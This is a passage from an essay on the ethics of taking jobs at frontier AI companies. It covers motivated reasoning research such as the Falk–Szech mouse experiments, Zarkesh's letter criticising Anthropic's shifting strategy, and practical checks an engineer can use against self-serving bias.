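The criticism is also mild. Few people have the best possible job for improving the world, and an Anthropic employee pointed out on the forum that Mechanize mostly did not claim altruistic motives. The criticism applies more to Barnett, who says he is still an effective altruist "in the senses that matter". By that standard, he has some reason to compare his options, but he has no duty to accept his critics' answer.

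### What can the founders change if the future is fixed?

The founders later published an essay called "The future of AI is already written", which Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. They argued that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. For example, when Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, money and tax collectors, although the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for thousands of years. The founders accepted that countries had restricted nuclear power, but said this was possible because other fuels could replace it. They argued that nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders expected full automation to be as hard to resist as nuclear weapons.

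Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied that people have more choice than the founders' theory allows. He pointed out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and that governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with coal. He also complained that nobody could disprove the theory, because the founders could say that any technology people had successfully restrained had never offered a decisive advantage. Kulveit objected in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the theory ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together.

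Drago also thinks the founders' behaviour contradicts their theory, since they would have no need to recruit engineers for something inevitable. This is not quite fair. The founders claimed that the outcome was fixed, but said there was still a choice between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it. They could consistently believe it was certain to happen and recruit engineers to make it happen sooner.

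But if other companies would soon have built the same training environments, Mechanize brings AI forward only a little. In the earlier invented example, advanced AI saved six million lives a year, but each lost year of preparation caused eight million expected deaths. At those rates, bringing AI forward by a week would save about 115,000 lives and cause about 153,000 expected deaths. Bringing it forward by only a day would save about 16,000 lives and cause about 22,000 expected deaths. If the founders' theory is right, the good they can claim shrinks in the same proportion as the harm, so a company that did more harm than good would still do so.

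The theory is also a weak argument against trying to slow AI down. The founders conceded that delaying or regulating a powerful technology might be possible, even if giving it up altogether was not. Many of their critics want only a delay, so that safety research can catch up.

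## How far do money and colleagues bend judgement?

Some of Mechanize's critics suspected that money had affected its founders' judgement. The same suspicion applies to anyone who finds good reasons to take a $500,000 job, and to safety researchers whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous. In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a conclusion affects how they look for or weigh evidence, often without their noticing. Unlike someone who is lying, they believe the conclusion.

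### How a wish becomes a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed decades of experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. The wish affects their search for reasons, when they recall facts and rules that favour the conclusion and overlook others they also know. They don't realise that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

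In one of her own studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. In a later study, people whose habits were under threat found fewer strengths in the research they read, but they still rated its strong points above its weak ones, so what they wanted to believe only partly determined their judgement.

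A wish may bend someone's judgement just by influencing which question they ask. In another experiment Kunda describes, people read about someone's behaviour and, days later, judged whether that person suited a particular job, which was for an extrovert in one group and an introvert in the other. Each group remembered more facts that fitted the job it was asked about and thought the person better suited to it, although nobody had anything to gain. An engineer who asks herself "Could offer A do some good?" will likewise remember different things from one who asks "Could offer A do harm?"

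Intending to be fair does little to prevent bias. When people judged research on capital punishment, they were harsher on studies they disagreed with, even when told to be unbiased. They stopped being harsher when they were asked what they would have thought if the same study had reached the opposite result. People also reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgement to others, but only if they knew this before seeing the evidence.

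A motivated reason can still be a good one. When people estimated the chance that a car was green, they usually made the mistake of ignoring how common green cars were. Those who answered as if they were the lawyer for a company with green cars did use that figure, at least when green cars were rare and using it helped their client. Similarly, the engineer may think about replaceability only because she wants the job, but that wouldn't make the argument weaker.

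Kunda admits that the evidence for a biased search of memory is mostly indirect and "by no means ironclad". She is more confident that wishes affect conclusions, because some of the experiments are hard to explain any other way.

A job can also change beliefs after someone accepts it. People who freely do something with foreseeable bad consequences often come to see it more favourably. Kunda suggests that they want to avoid concluding that they were fools, and the change disappears if they can reassure themselves in some unrelated way. An engineer who had doubts about the product job might lose them after taking it. One who turned down an extra $300,000 a year has a similar reason to become surer that the company is dangerous.

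### Why the career sums are easy to bend

If people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, the risk of self-deception is greatest where almost any answer can be justified. A plumber who wants to think a joint is sound will learn otherwise if it leaks, but the engineer will never find out whether she made AI arrive half an hour sooner or whether that half-hour mattered.

Her plan to do the product job and donate $200,000 a year is worth 2.6 a year if there is a 30% chance that the post she would fund is empty for lack of money. Working at the nonprofit is worth 4. She remembers someone there complaining about funding, so she raises the chance to 35%. She also decides that the nonprofit must have plenty of good applicants, so she cuts its gain from hiring her from 0.4 of a worker to 0.3. The plan is now worth 3.1 and the nonprofit job 3. Neither change would seem dishonest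 to a friend, and an engineer who disliked AI companies could just as easily move both numbers the other way.

### Four experiments on self-serving judgement

In a bargaining experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit over a road accident, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Both read the same file, but the motorcyclists expected a judge to award more and thought a higher settlement was fair. When people learned their roles only after reading the file, the gap was much smaller and more pairs settled. By this logic, the engineer would have done better to form an opinion of AI companies before one of them made her an offer.

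Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose between two ways of dividing money with another person. Participants could find out at no cost whether the option that paid them more would hurt the other person, but many chose not to. A product engineer can do something similar by never asking how her product's revenue will be spent.

Christine Exley found that people can use risk as an excuse not to give. When they chose between money for themselves and a gift to charity, they treated a chance that the gift would achieve nothing as a strong reason to keep the money. The same chance bothered them much less when their own money was not at stake. The nonprofit job carries a similar risk, because most evaluations probably change nothing. An engineer who wants the higher salary may give this real drawback more weight than she would if both jobs paid the same.

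A study of debating competitions by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele is the closest of the four to working life. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, so the two sides should have started with similar opinions. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side and became more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. An employee who spends years defending her company's approach, or a campaigner who spends years attacking it, might persuade herself in the same way.

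### Do people use the replacement excuse?

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved many of them. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs over €20, and a mouse died if they agreed on a split. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken people's moral values.

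Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the claim unfounded and said the results supported the opposite interpretation. Another problem is that the bargainers played ten rounds, while the people deciding alone chose once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repetition. Their participants in Zurich could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but taking the money cancelled a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the proportion of participants who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

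| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41% | 69% |
| **Bargaining in pairs** | 42% | 75% |

Repetition made a large difference, while bargaining made little. About 40% of the people who decided alone ten times named the same price in every round, and they were no greedier than people who decided once. Of those who changed their price, 89% dropped to 10 francs or less in at least one round. Part of the increase comes from counting each person's lowest price. Using each person's median price instead, the share after ten rounds of deciding alone is 57%, still well above 41%. The engineer faces something similar if recruiters keep contacting her, because she has to refuse every time to avoid taking the job.

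#### When one refusal cannot save the mice

The bargaining experiment is weak evidence about the replacement excuse, because either person in a pair could save the mouse by refusing. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) put 128 people into groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone who chose the money got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person chose it, so no one could save them alone. In the groups, 59% took the money, compared with 46% of people deciding alone, and every group lost all its mice. The 46% matches the 2013 figure and comes from the same number of people, so the two mouse experiments probably share a comparison group.

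The difference of 13 percentage points is only just statistically significant, but the effect appeared again in a second experiment with 481 people. Each person could keep €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. The money was kept by 40% of people deciding alone and 58% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. The journal version by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) reports the same pattern.

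Other people's behaviour also mattered. When group members chose one after another and could see earlier choices, 72% kept the money, and almost nobody gave it up once someone else had kept it. Only two of these 30 groups saved their donation. When the groups played a second time, selfish choices rose by another 13 or 14 percentage points, while people deciding alone hardly changed their choices.

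These people correctly believed that someone else would do the harm, so they were not necessarily fooling themselves. If the other seven members of a group refused as often as people deciding alone, the chance that all seven would refuse would be about 1.3%. One more refusal would then save about a tenth of a mouse on average. People who thought their choice mattered more were less likely to take the money. Of the 17 who expected nobody else in their group to take it, only one took it. Falk and Szech also paid 87 outsiders to predict the charity results, and the outsiders' predictions were close to the participants' own. This suggests that participants had not exaggerated other people's selfishness to excuse themselves.

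Even among those who were certain that refusing would save no mice, about 18% refused, much as George refuses the laboratory job.

The engineer cannot use the mouse groups' excuse, because in those groups one selfish choice did all the damage and further ones added none. If she accepts an AI company's offer, the company gains 0.4 of a worker, and the harm grows with each person who joins. But being one of thousands of employees may feel much like being one of eight people in a group. If she treats 0.4 as almost zero, she makes the kind of mistake that Falk and Szech did not find in their participants.

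#### What a social norm can block

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) asked whether people use the excuse less when a clear social norm condemns the selfish act. They cautiously concluded that their data were consistent with a norm limiting the excuse's effect. In a 2017 version of the paper, they had claimed that people did not use the excuse at all where such a norm existed, and used it more readily where none did. The softer wording is probably safer. In another experimental market, moral restraint disappeared completely when others could step in, even though participants agreed that the excuse was bad.

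If norms do help, it matters who the engineer's colleagues are. At the nonprofit, people might ask her to explain why she was leaving to build products for a frontier company. Everyone at the company has made the same choice, so nobody there would ask, and she would lose the norm when she most needed it. This is an extrapolation from experiments on students. Colleagues can also bias judgement in the other direction. In a circle where everyone condemns AI companies, an engineer might reject a useful safety job because accepting it would be embarrassing.

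### What do AI workers believe about the danger?

If pay and colleagues made people complacent, employees of frontier companies would probably worry less about AI than comparable people elsewhere. The surveys are poor evidence on this because their headline results don't separate researchers by employer.

The results also depend heavily on the question. According to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI advances would lead to extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI and causing such an outcome, although this should be less likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind. A five-point difference between two companies would therefore mean little unless their staff had answered the same question.

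Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned about it. This need not contradict the 2022 survey, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and spend little time worrying about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because reading about the danger makes people worry, though people who already worry are also more likely to read about it.

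The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, allows a rough comparison between companies. A copy of the signatories from 28 July lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had 5,300 employees two months later, so about 10% of its staff had signed. For OpenAI, the share is between 4% and 7%, depending on how far it had got with its plan to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000.

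This fits what Coxon said after working at both companies. In posts quoted by TechSpot (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed the letter, which made signing easier for his staff, and the letter did not measure how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was. Some people who feared one may have thought the letter too weak to sign.

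Coxon also said that senior staff were more worried than others. If money simply made people feel safe, one would expect senior staff to be less worried, since they usually own the most shares. Hubinger, a senior employee of Anthropic, also warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, though Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* notes that he did not think present models posed that risk. Well-paid people can evidently still believe that their industry is extremely dangerous.

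Pay might instead affect how people compare their employer with its rivals. Someone who is sure AI is dangerous can still take the job comfortably if they believe that their own company is the most careful, or that a worse company would otherwise win. A useful survey would therefore ask staff at each company which developer they trusted most, as well as how dangerous they thought AI was. If nearly all of them named their own employer, most would have to be wrong.

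### Does the job change people, or do different people take it?

Suppose 1,000 engineers get offers from a frontier company, and half of them think AI is very dangerous. If 10% of the worried engineers accept and 30% of the others do, the company hires 50 worried people and 150 unworried ones. In a survey, 25% of the new staff would then say they were worried, compared with 56% of the people who declined, even though nobody had changed their mind.

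Resignations would widen the gap. If half of the 50 worried employees later left, only 14% of those remaining would be worried, and it would look as if the job had gradually reassured people.

Selection can also hide the effect of pay and colleagues on judgement. Suppose a company with a reputation for caution attracts people who put the chance of catastrophe at 30% on average, and a few years of good pay and friendly colleagues reduce this to 20%. If the average outside is 10%, a survey would find its staff twice as worried as everyone else. Working there would seem to make people more worried, when it had actually made them less worried. These figures are invented, but Anthropic could be like this, since it has always attracted people who worry about AI.

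A 1965 study of smokers had the same problem. They were less persuaded than non-smokers by a government report on the dangers of smoking, which looks like wishful thinking, but Kunda points out that they may have thought smoking was less dangerous before they read it. Her caffeine study was less open to this objection because it included men.

In a good study of AI workers, researchers would survey people before they applied for jobs, since hoping for an offer might already change their beliefs. They would repeat the same questions two years later, whether or not those people had joined a company. Those who joined might still have changed their minds for other reasons, so the best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly passed a company's interviews and applicants who narrowly failed, because luck decides much of who passes in close cases. If those who passed became less worried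 and those who failed did not, the offer or the job would be the likely cause.

### From ten euros to half a million dollars

The participants in the mouse and charity experiments were choosing whether to take €10. The engineer's offers differ by $300,000 a year, and her choice will also determine who her colleagues are. Larger stakes could distort her judgement more, as the serious health risk did in the caffeine study.

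Larger stakes could also make her more careful, and she has weeks to decide. People who want an accurate answer avoid some errors, but they can think carefully and still be biased. In a study of views on raising the drinking age to 21, people who cared more about the issue thought harder about both sides' arguments but still found more fault with their opponents'. They also held stronger views to begin with, so the importance of the issue may not have been the cause.

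The mouse experiment was also more private than the engineer's choice. Participants received their money in sealed envelopes, so even the staff who handed them out didn't know what anyone had earned. The engineer's friends will know where she works. That could restrain her if they disapprove of the company, but it could also push her towards whichever job they admire, regardless of how much good it does.

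The harm also differs. A participant who acted alone and took the money knew that one mouse would die, while the engineer would slightly raise the chance of a disaster that may never happen. Exley's results suggest that such uncertainty makes excuses easier, so the mouse experiment may understate the problem. But the engineer might hesitate far more over a risk to billions of people than over a mouse.

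Even taken at face value, the experiments do not show that most people who accept a job like offer A have deceived themselves. Being in a group raised the share who took the money by 13 percentage points, so it seems to have changed the decision of about one person in eight. Many who took it in a group would also have taken it alone, and 41% refused even in a group. The engineer also can't correct for bias by subtracting 13 points from her own estimates, because nobody knows how large her bias is. If most of her friends want AI development to stop, they may even bias her against the job.

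## How can motivated reasoning about an AI job be detected?

The engineer cannot find her own bias by introspection, because a biased argument feels the same as a fair one. She can look for signs of bias, such as what she left out of her reasoning and when she changed her mind, though most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

### Zhang's critique of effective altruism

In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, Zhang (2021) argued that his own movement is badly placed to avoid wishful thinking. Many effective altruists believe in an answer before they start looking for one, they rarely learn whether a project worked, and they have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. He admitted that he had listed only the features that made the movement look bad, and that its habit of open argument counts in its favour.

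He quotes a consultant who estimated the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for the start-up developing it. The start-up paid him well and sent him to nice places, but never pressed him for a good result. Years later the consultant reread his paper and found that almost every estimate leaned slightly in the device's favour. He had believed he was being objective, and the reviewers had not noticed because each estimate was reasonable by itself.

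Small shifts in estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied together. The engineer's donation from offer A, for example, counts in full only if the nonprofit lacks money for the post, the person it hires would not otherwise have done equally good safety work, and the engineer keeps giving. If her honest estimates of these chances are 55%, 75% and 75%, offer A is worth 2.7 a year, compared with 4 for the nonprofit job. If she raises each chance by ten percentage points, her estimate for offer A rises to 4.3, above the nonprofit job.

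*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that experiments tend to understate bias because it can enter at several stages of someone's thinking and compound. It adds that bias has more influence where there is little direct evidence, as in predictions about AI.

Even an unbiased reader can be misled by who chooses to speak. A friend of Zhang's who traded cryptocurrency noticed that most start-ups entering the field made sense only if bitcoin rose more than fivefold. People who doubted it would rise that much had not founded start-ups in the field. Similarly, the advisers who tell effective altruists to work at effective-altruist organisations have already chosen to work at one. Zhang largely agrees with their advice, but he thinks readers should know how the advisers were selected.

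Zhang looked for evidence of motivated reasoning in other people's mistakes. Innocent mistakes should make projects look worse as well as better, while wishful ones should mostly make them look better. A researcher at Open Philanthropy followed up some of the career changes that 80,000 Hours had claimed credit for in 2018, and some of the people involved gave the organization much less credit than it had claimed. In 2015 Giving What We Can estimated that 5% of its members would stop giving each year, which Zhang thinks was too optimistic. An outside reviewer gave a lower estimate of the impact of a charity preparing for global food shortages than the charity had claimed, but still thought the impact was large.

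#### What Zhang concedes

Zhang called his argument "half-baked at best". He had searched for examples, and he claimed only that they were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning. Readers offered examples that suggested the opposite. An organisation that taught effective altruists to reason better had decided that its early courses achieved little, and dropped much of the material. Someone who assessed AI projects for Open Philanthropy usually concluded that they were nearly as likely to do harm as good.

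A year later, Zhang added that he had treated effective altruists as one group, although a small core makes most of the important decisions. He also said he had criticised only what people did, when what they failed to do might be the bigger problem. He knew of no decision that the post had improved.

Estimates can also be biased in one direction without motivated reasoning. Suppose three jobs are equally good, and the engineer's estimate of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Whichever job she ranks first will look about 1.7 better than it is, on average, because she is more likely to rank a job first if she has overestimated it. Zhang acknowledged that this effect, known as the optimiser's curse, could produce the pattern he had found. But random error would put the best-paid job first only a third of the time, so it is a poor explanation if she keeps overrating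 whichever job pays most.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that standard psychology experiments often cannot show that a wish for a political conclusion affected people's reasoning. It is even harder to show that a wish for a particular conclusion affected one engineer's decision about an AI job.

### What it might look like in a decision about an AI job

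One sign of motivated reasoning is an argument that occurs to someone only after the offer. An engineer might never have thought about replaceability until a recruiter named a salary, and then find it convincing within a week. The argument could still be sound, and an offer gives anyone a reason to think harder about AI companies. But thinking harder should also turn up new reasons to refuse, so if every new argument favours accepting, she should suspect that her reasoning is motivated.

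She might also compare offer A with too few alternatives. One reader of Zhang's post admitted doing this with smaller choices. He had started eating more animal products, telling himself that avoiding them used up willpower he needed for important work. He never checked whether that was true, and nearly all his rough calculations gave the answer he wanted. An engineer who says product work will pay for her donations makes the same mistake if she hasn't asked what else would pay for them.

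Her reason for staying might also change while the job stays the same. Suppose she joins the product team to earn money to donate, but spends it on a house and says she is there to learn. Two years later she has stopped learning, and says the company needs people like her. Each reason might be true when she gives it, and people do discover good reasons for staying that they could not have known when they joined. She can test her latest reason by asking whether she would apply for the job today for that reason alone.

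### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

A whole company can change its reasons in this way. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says this happened at Anthropic, which he joined in October 2024. He worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better.

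He had joined believing that AI would be safer in the hands of people who understood the danger. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to act well, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He was gradually disturbed by how strong a reason the company seemed to need before it would risk falling behind.

Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He thinks competition also explains why it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company kept building more powerful models under every version of the plan. There is an innocent explanation for the changes, since its competitors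 were changing too and a sensible plan for 2021 might be a bad one for 2026.

Zarkesh thinks the need to stay ahead also distorted how people at Anthropic saw their competitors. The company justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would weaken that justification, so Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of it. Zarkesh felt the same pressure. As other companies came to share Anthropic's worries, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work had done harm. He writes that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

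He wants Anthropic to trust its competitors enough to agree on a way of slowing down. He does not ask it to close, and he credits it with valuable safety research and with recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He cites OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text, which companies normally guard closely, as a sign of good faith. But he accepts that OpenAI may expect to benefit from an agreement based on those figures. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) emphasises his practical point that Anthropic's good example may have little effect on other companies unless they trust each other.

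A current Anthropic employee could answer that OpenAI deserves the distrust. It reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and it used former employees' equity to keep them quiet. Zarkesh explains why Anthropic's staff might be motivated to believe the worst of OpenAI, but they could still be right.

A better test is for an employee to write down now what OpenAI would have to do to earn more of her trust. If it does those things and she immediately thinks of new objections, Zarkesh's explanation becomes more likely.

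#### What can a former employee's testimony show?

Zarkesh is a good witness to what he believed and to the arguments he heard at work. Coxon had already said that people at Anthropic felt they had to win because nobody else would act responsibly, so two former employees describe the same belief. But Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's posts had spread widely, and they may have influenced how he remembered his time there.

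He can also describe events that outsiders can check, such as the change to the pause commitment. He is a much weaker witness on whether Anthropic has done more harm than good, because that depends on what other companies would have done without it, and he had no special way of knowing that. He also could not see why his colleagues believed what they did.

Leaving a company exposes people to new influences. After he left, Zarkesh spent three months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and he says his views shifted a good deal as a result. He may have escaped a group that shared his biases, or he may have absorbed the views of a new one. He also has a motive to believe he was right to leave, because he gave up the job.

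People leave for many reasons, so a count of departures would not show how many employees have turned against the company. VKTR's *A World in Peril* lists three people besides Sharma who left Anthropic in early 2026. One became OpenAI's head of preparedness, and two wanted to start something new. Even Sharma, who warned in February that the world was in peril, said he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic and was proud of his efforts, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

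A record made before someone takes a job is better evidence than what they remember afterwards. Because Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic before he started there, readers can compare them with whatever he says in a few years. If he no longer has those doubts, readers can ask which new facts changed his mind.

### Do safety advocates have the same problem?

After someone posted an essay by Mechanize's founders on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found its arguments reasonable but could not trust them because the founders' business was to speed up AI. Another replied that the same suspicion applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. The second reader said that MIRI paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000, and that its donations would probably stop if they announced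 that the danger was very small.

Others thought the comparison unfair. One of them said a researcher on OpenAI's preparedness team had a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000, with perhaps another $500,000 in shares, and thought Matthew Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and could earn more by returning to industry.

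A salary gives someone a financial reason to hold an opinion only to the extent that changing it would lose them money. By that measure, Soares has little reason to exaggerate the danger, while a campaigner with no other marketable skills might have a strong one. The engineer would earn less at the nonprofit than at the company, so if she works at the nonprofit, she has a financial reason to become less worried about AI.

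Yudkowsky wrote that a donor had given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's direction twice. In 2001 he decided that making AI safe might be a problem in itself, and in the early 2020s he concluded that technical research would not solve it in time.

Barnett replied that his old posts showed he had formed his views on AI risk before he could profit from them. He also thought that friends and colleagues influence people far more than money does. One reader accepted that he was not lying, but pointed out that people who deceive themselves will sometimes make large sacrifices to keep their story consistent. The posts are good evidence that his opinions did not come from Mechanize, but they cannot show whether owning part of the company makes him slower to revise them.

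If Barnett is right about friends, safety advocates are at least as vulnerable to motivated reasoning as anyone else. An evaluator who decides the danger is small might keep her salary for a while but could lose the respect of most of the people she knows.

#### A motive does not make an argument false

Knowing why someone makes a claim helps the engineer decide how much to trust it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the nonprofit's post is unfilled for lack of money. A recruiter at the AI company tells her that safety organisations badly need donations. He would say this whether or not it was true, so she should leave her estimate at 30%.

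Suppose the nonprofit's director, who wants to hire her, admits that her money would be more useful than her work. If the director is three times as likely to say this when money is the obstacle as when it isn't, she should raise her probability that it is to 56%. But if the recruiter shows her the nonprofit's accounts, his motive hardly matters, because she can read the figures herself. She only needs to check whether he has left anything out.

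It is also easy to accuse anyone of motivated reasoning instead of answering their argument. Several readers of the Mechanize essay spent more effort on its authors' incentives than on their arguments. To show that Barnett is wrong that faster AI will do more good than harm, his critics need evidence about AI.

#### Refusing a job to look pure

Fear of being accused of motivated reasoning can also put people off useful work. In the earlier example, a year on the company's safety team was worth 5.6 and a year at the nonprofit was worth 4. If those figures are right and the engineer turned down the safety job to avoid looking greedy, the value of the engineer's work would fall by 1.6 a year at the nonprofit, or by all 5.6 if there were no other useful job to go to.

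Someone inclined to turn down a job on an AI company's safety team can ask herself whether she would still refuse if nobody she knew would ever find out where she worked. She would if she thinks that the company is dangerous and that the safety team makes it stronger, but not if she mainly dreads telling her friends.

### Checks to make before and after accepting

No single check catches every kind of bias, and some only make it easier to act once she has noticed a problem.

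| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write the case before learning the pay | Arguments that appear only after the offer | A wish for the job that she already had |
| Compare at least three alternatives | A better option she had ignored | A bias in how she values all of them |
| Imagine the salaries swapped | Arguments that convince her only when the pay is high | The influence of status and friends |
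| Ask a critic with nothing to gain | Missing steps and one-sided estimates | Errors that only a specialist would see |
| Fix conditions for leaving in advance | A reason for staying that keeps changing | Harms she did not think to list |
| Keep savings and friends outside the company | Doubts that nobody at work would raise | Biases that her outside friends share |

#### Before the decision

Offer A looks better than the nonprofit job only if *p*, the chance that the nonprofit's post is empty for lack of money, is above 0.44. Before she learns the pay, the engineer should write down her estimate of *p*, her evidence for it and what would change her mind. She can't be completely impartial, because she will have some idea what frontier companies pay, but a dated note makes it harder to misstate later what she believed.

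Suppose she writes 0.3, because Coefficient Giving says that the field has more good projects than people. After the offer, she thinks *p* is 0.5. If the nonprofit has since told her about a good candidate it could not afford, the change is reasonable. If only the offer is new, she should go back to 0.3. If she had never considered *p* before the offer, she could get an estimate from someone who knows the field but has not heard about the offer.

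Even a high *p* does not favor offer A once she considers more alternatives, since she could donate just as much from the safety team's salary. She could also look for a software job outside AI. If a hospital supplier paid her $400,000, she could donate $200,000 and live on what the nonprofit would have paid, while avoiding the harm she attributes to product engineering. If she still prefers offer A to both alternatives, she probably wants it for some reason other than the donations.

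Next, she can imagine that the product job pays $200,000 and the nonprofit job $500,000. She would then have no extra money to donate from offer A, so that reason for taking it should disappear. But she could still learn the same things there. If she would not spend two years in product engineering for $200,000 in order to learn them, the experience is probably not what attracts her.

Recruiters, the nonprofit's director and her future colleagues have something to gain from her decision. A friend in another field does not, but he may also have little reason to study her argument properly. In *Motivation gaps*, a sceptic about AI risk concedes that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy. To give her friend a reason to study her argument, she could pay him for an afternoon's work, whatever he concludes.

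The reviewers of the medical-device paper missed its bias because each estimate looked reasonable on its own. Her friend should therefore look at her estimates together. He could estimate ten quantities himself before seeing hers, then count how many of hers are more favourable to offer A. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favour it only about 1% of the time. She might have a good reason for such a result, such as knowing more about AI than he does and thinking the danger is smaller, but she should be able to say what it is.

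#### After the decision

80,000 Hours advises people at frontier companies to notice if their role changes and no longer has the effect they wanted. It also advises them to be ready to quit but does not specify exactly when, so the engineer has to decide that herself. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because she can always decide that it hasn't happened yet.

If she joins the safety team, she could decide in advance to leave if the company moves her to product work, or if none of the team's findings has changed or delayed a release within 18 months. If she takes the product job as preparation, she could set a date for applying to safety organisations. If she takes it to earn money to donate, she could resolve to leave after any year in which she gives less than $200,000.

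She should give a dated copy of her conditions for leaving to someone outside the company, because people can abandon a commitment just when keeping it starts to require a sacrifice, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. But circumstances change, and a safety team may need her most when things are going badly. She could plan to leave when one of her conditions is met unless she can persuade the person holding the copy that she should stay.

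80,000 Hours also warns employees against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. It suggests spending time with people who share their values and are trying to judge the risks accurately, perhaps by doing some of their work alongside an outside research group. It accepts that colleagues can also change someone's mind with good arguments. The engineer should test the opinions she picks up at work on people who would lose nothing if she were wrong, but she doesn't have to distrust them all.

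Money saved outside the company makes it easier to act on a doubt. Carlsmith planned to live so that he could leave Anthropic comfortably, or cope if its shares lost their value, though he recognised that the shares might still distort his judgement. A reader asked why he was willing to take shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The engineer would have the same problem on the safety team. If she owned $500,000 of shares and one of her findings delayed a release, she would lose $50,000 if the price fell 10% as a result. She could ask for more of her pay in cash, or sell her shares as soon as the rules allow.
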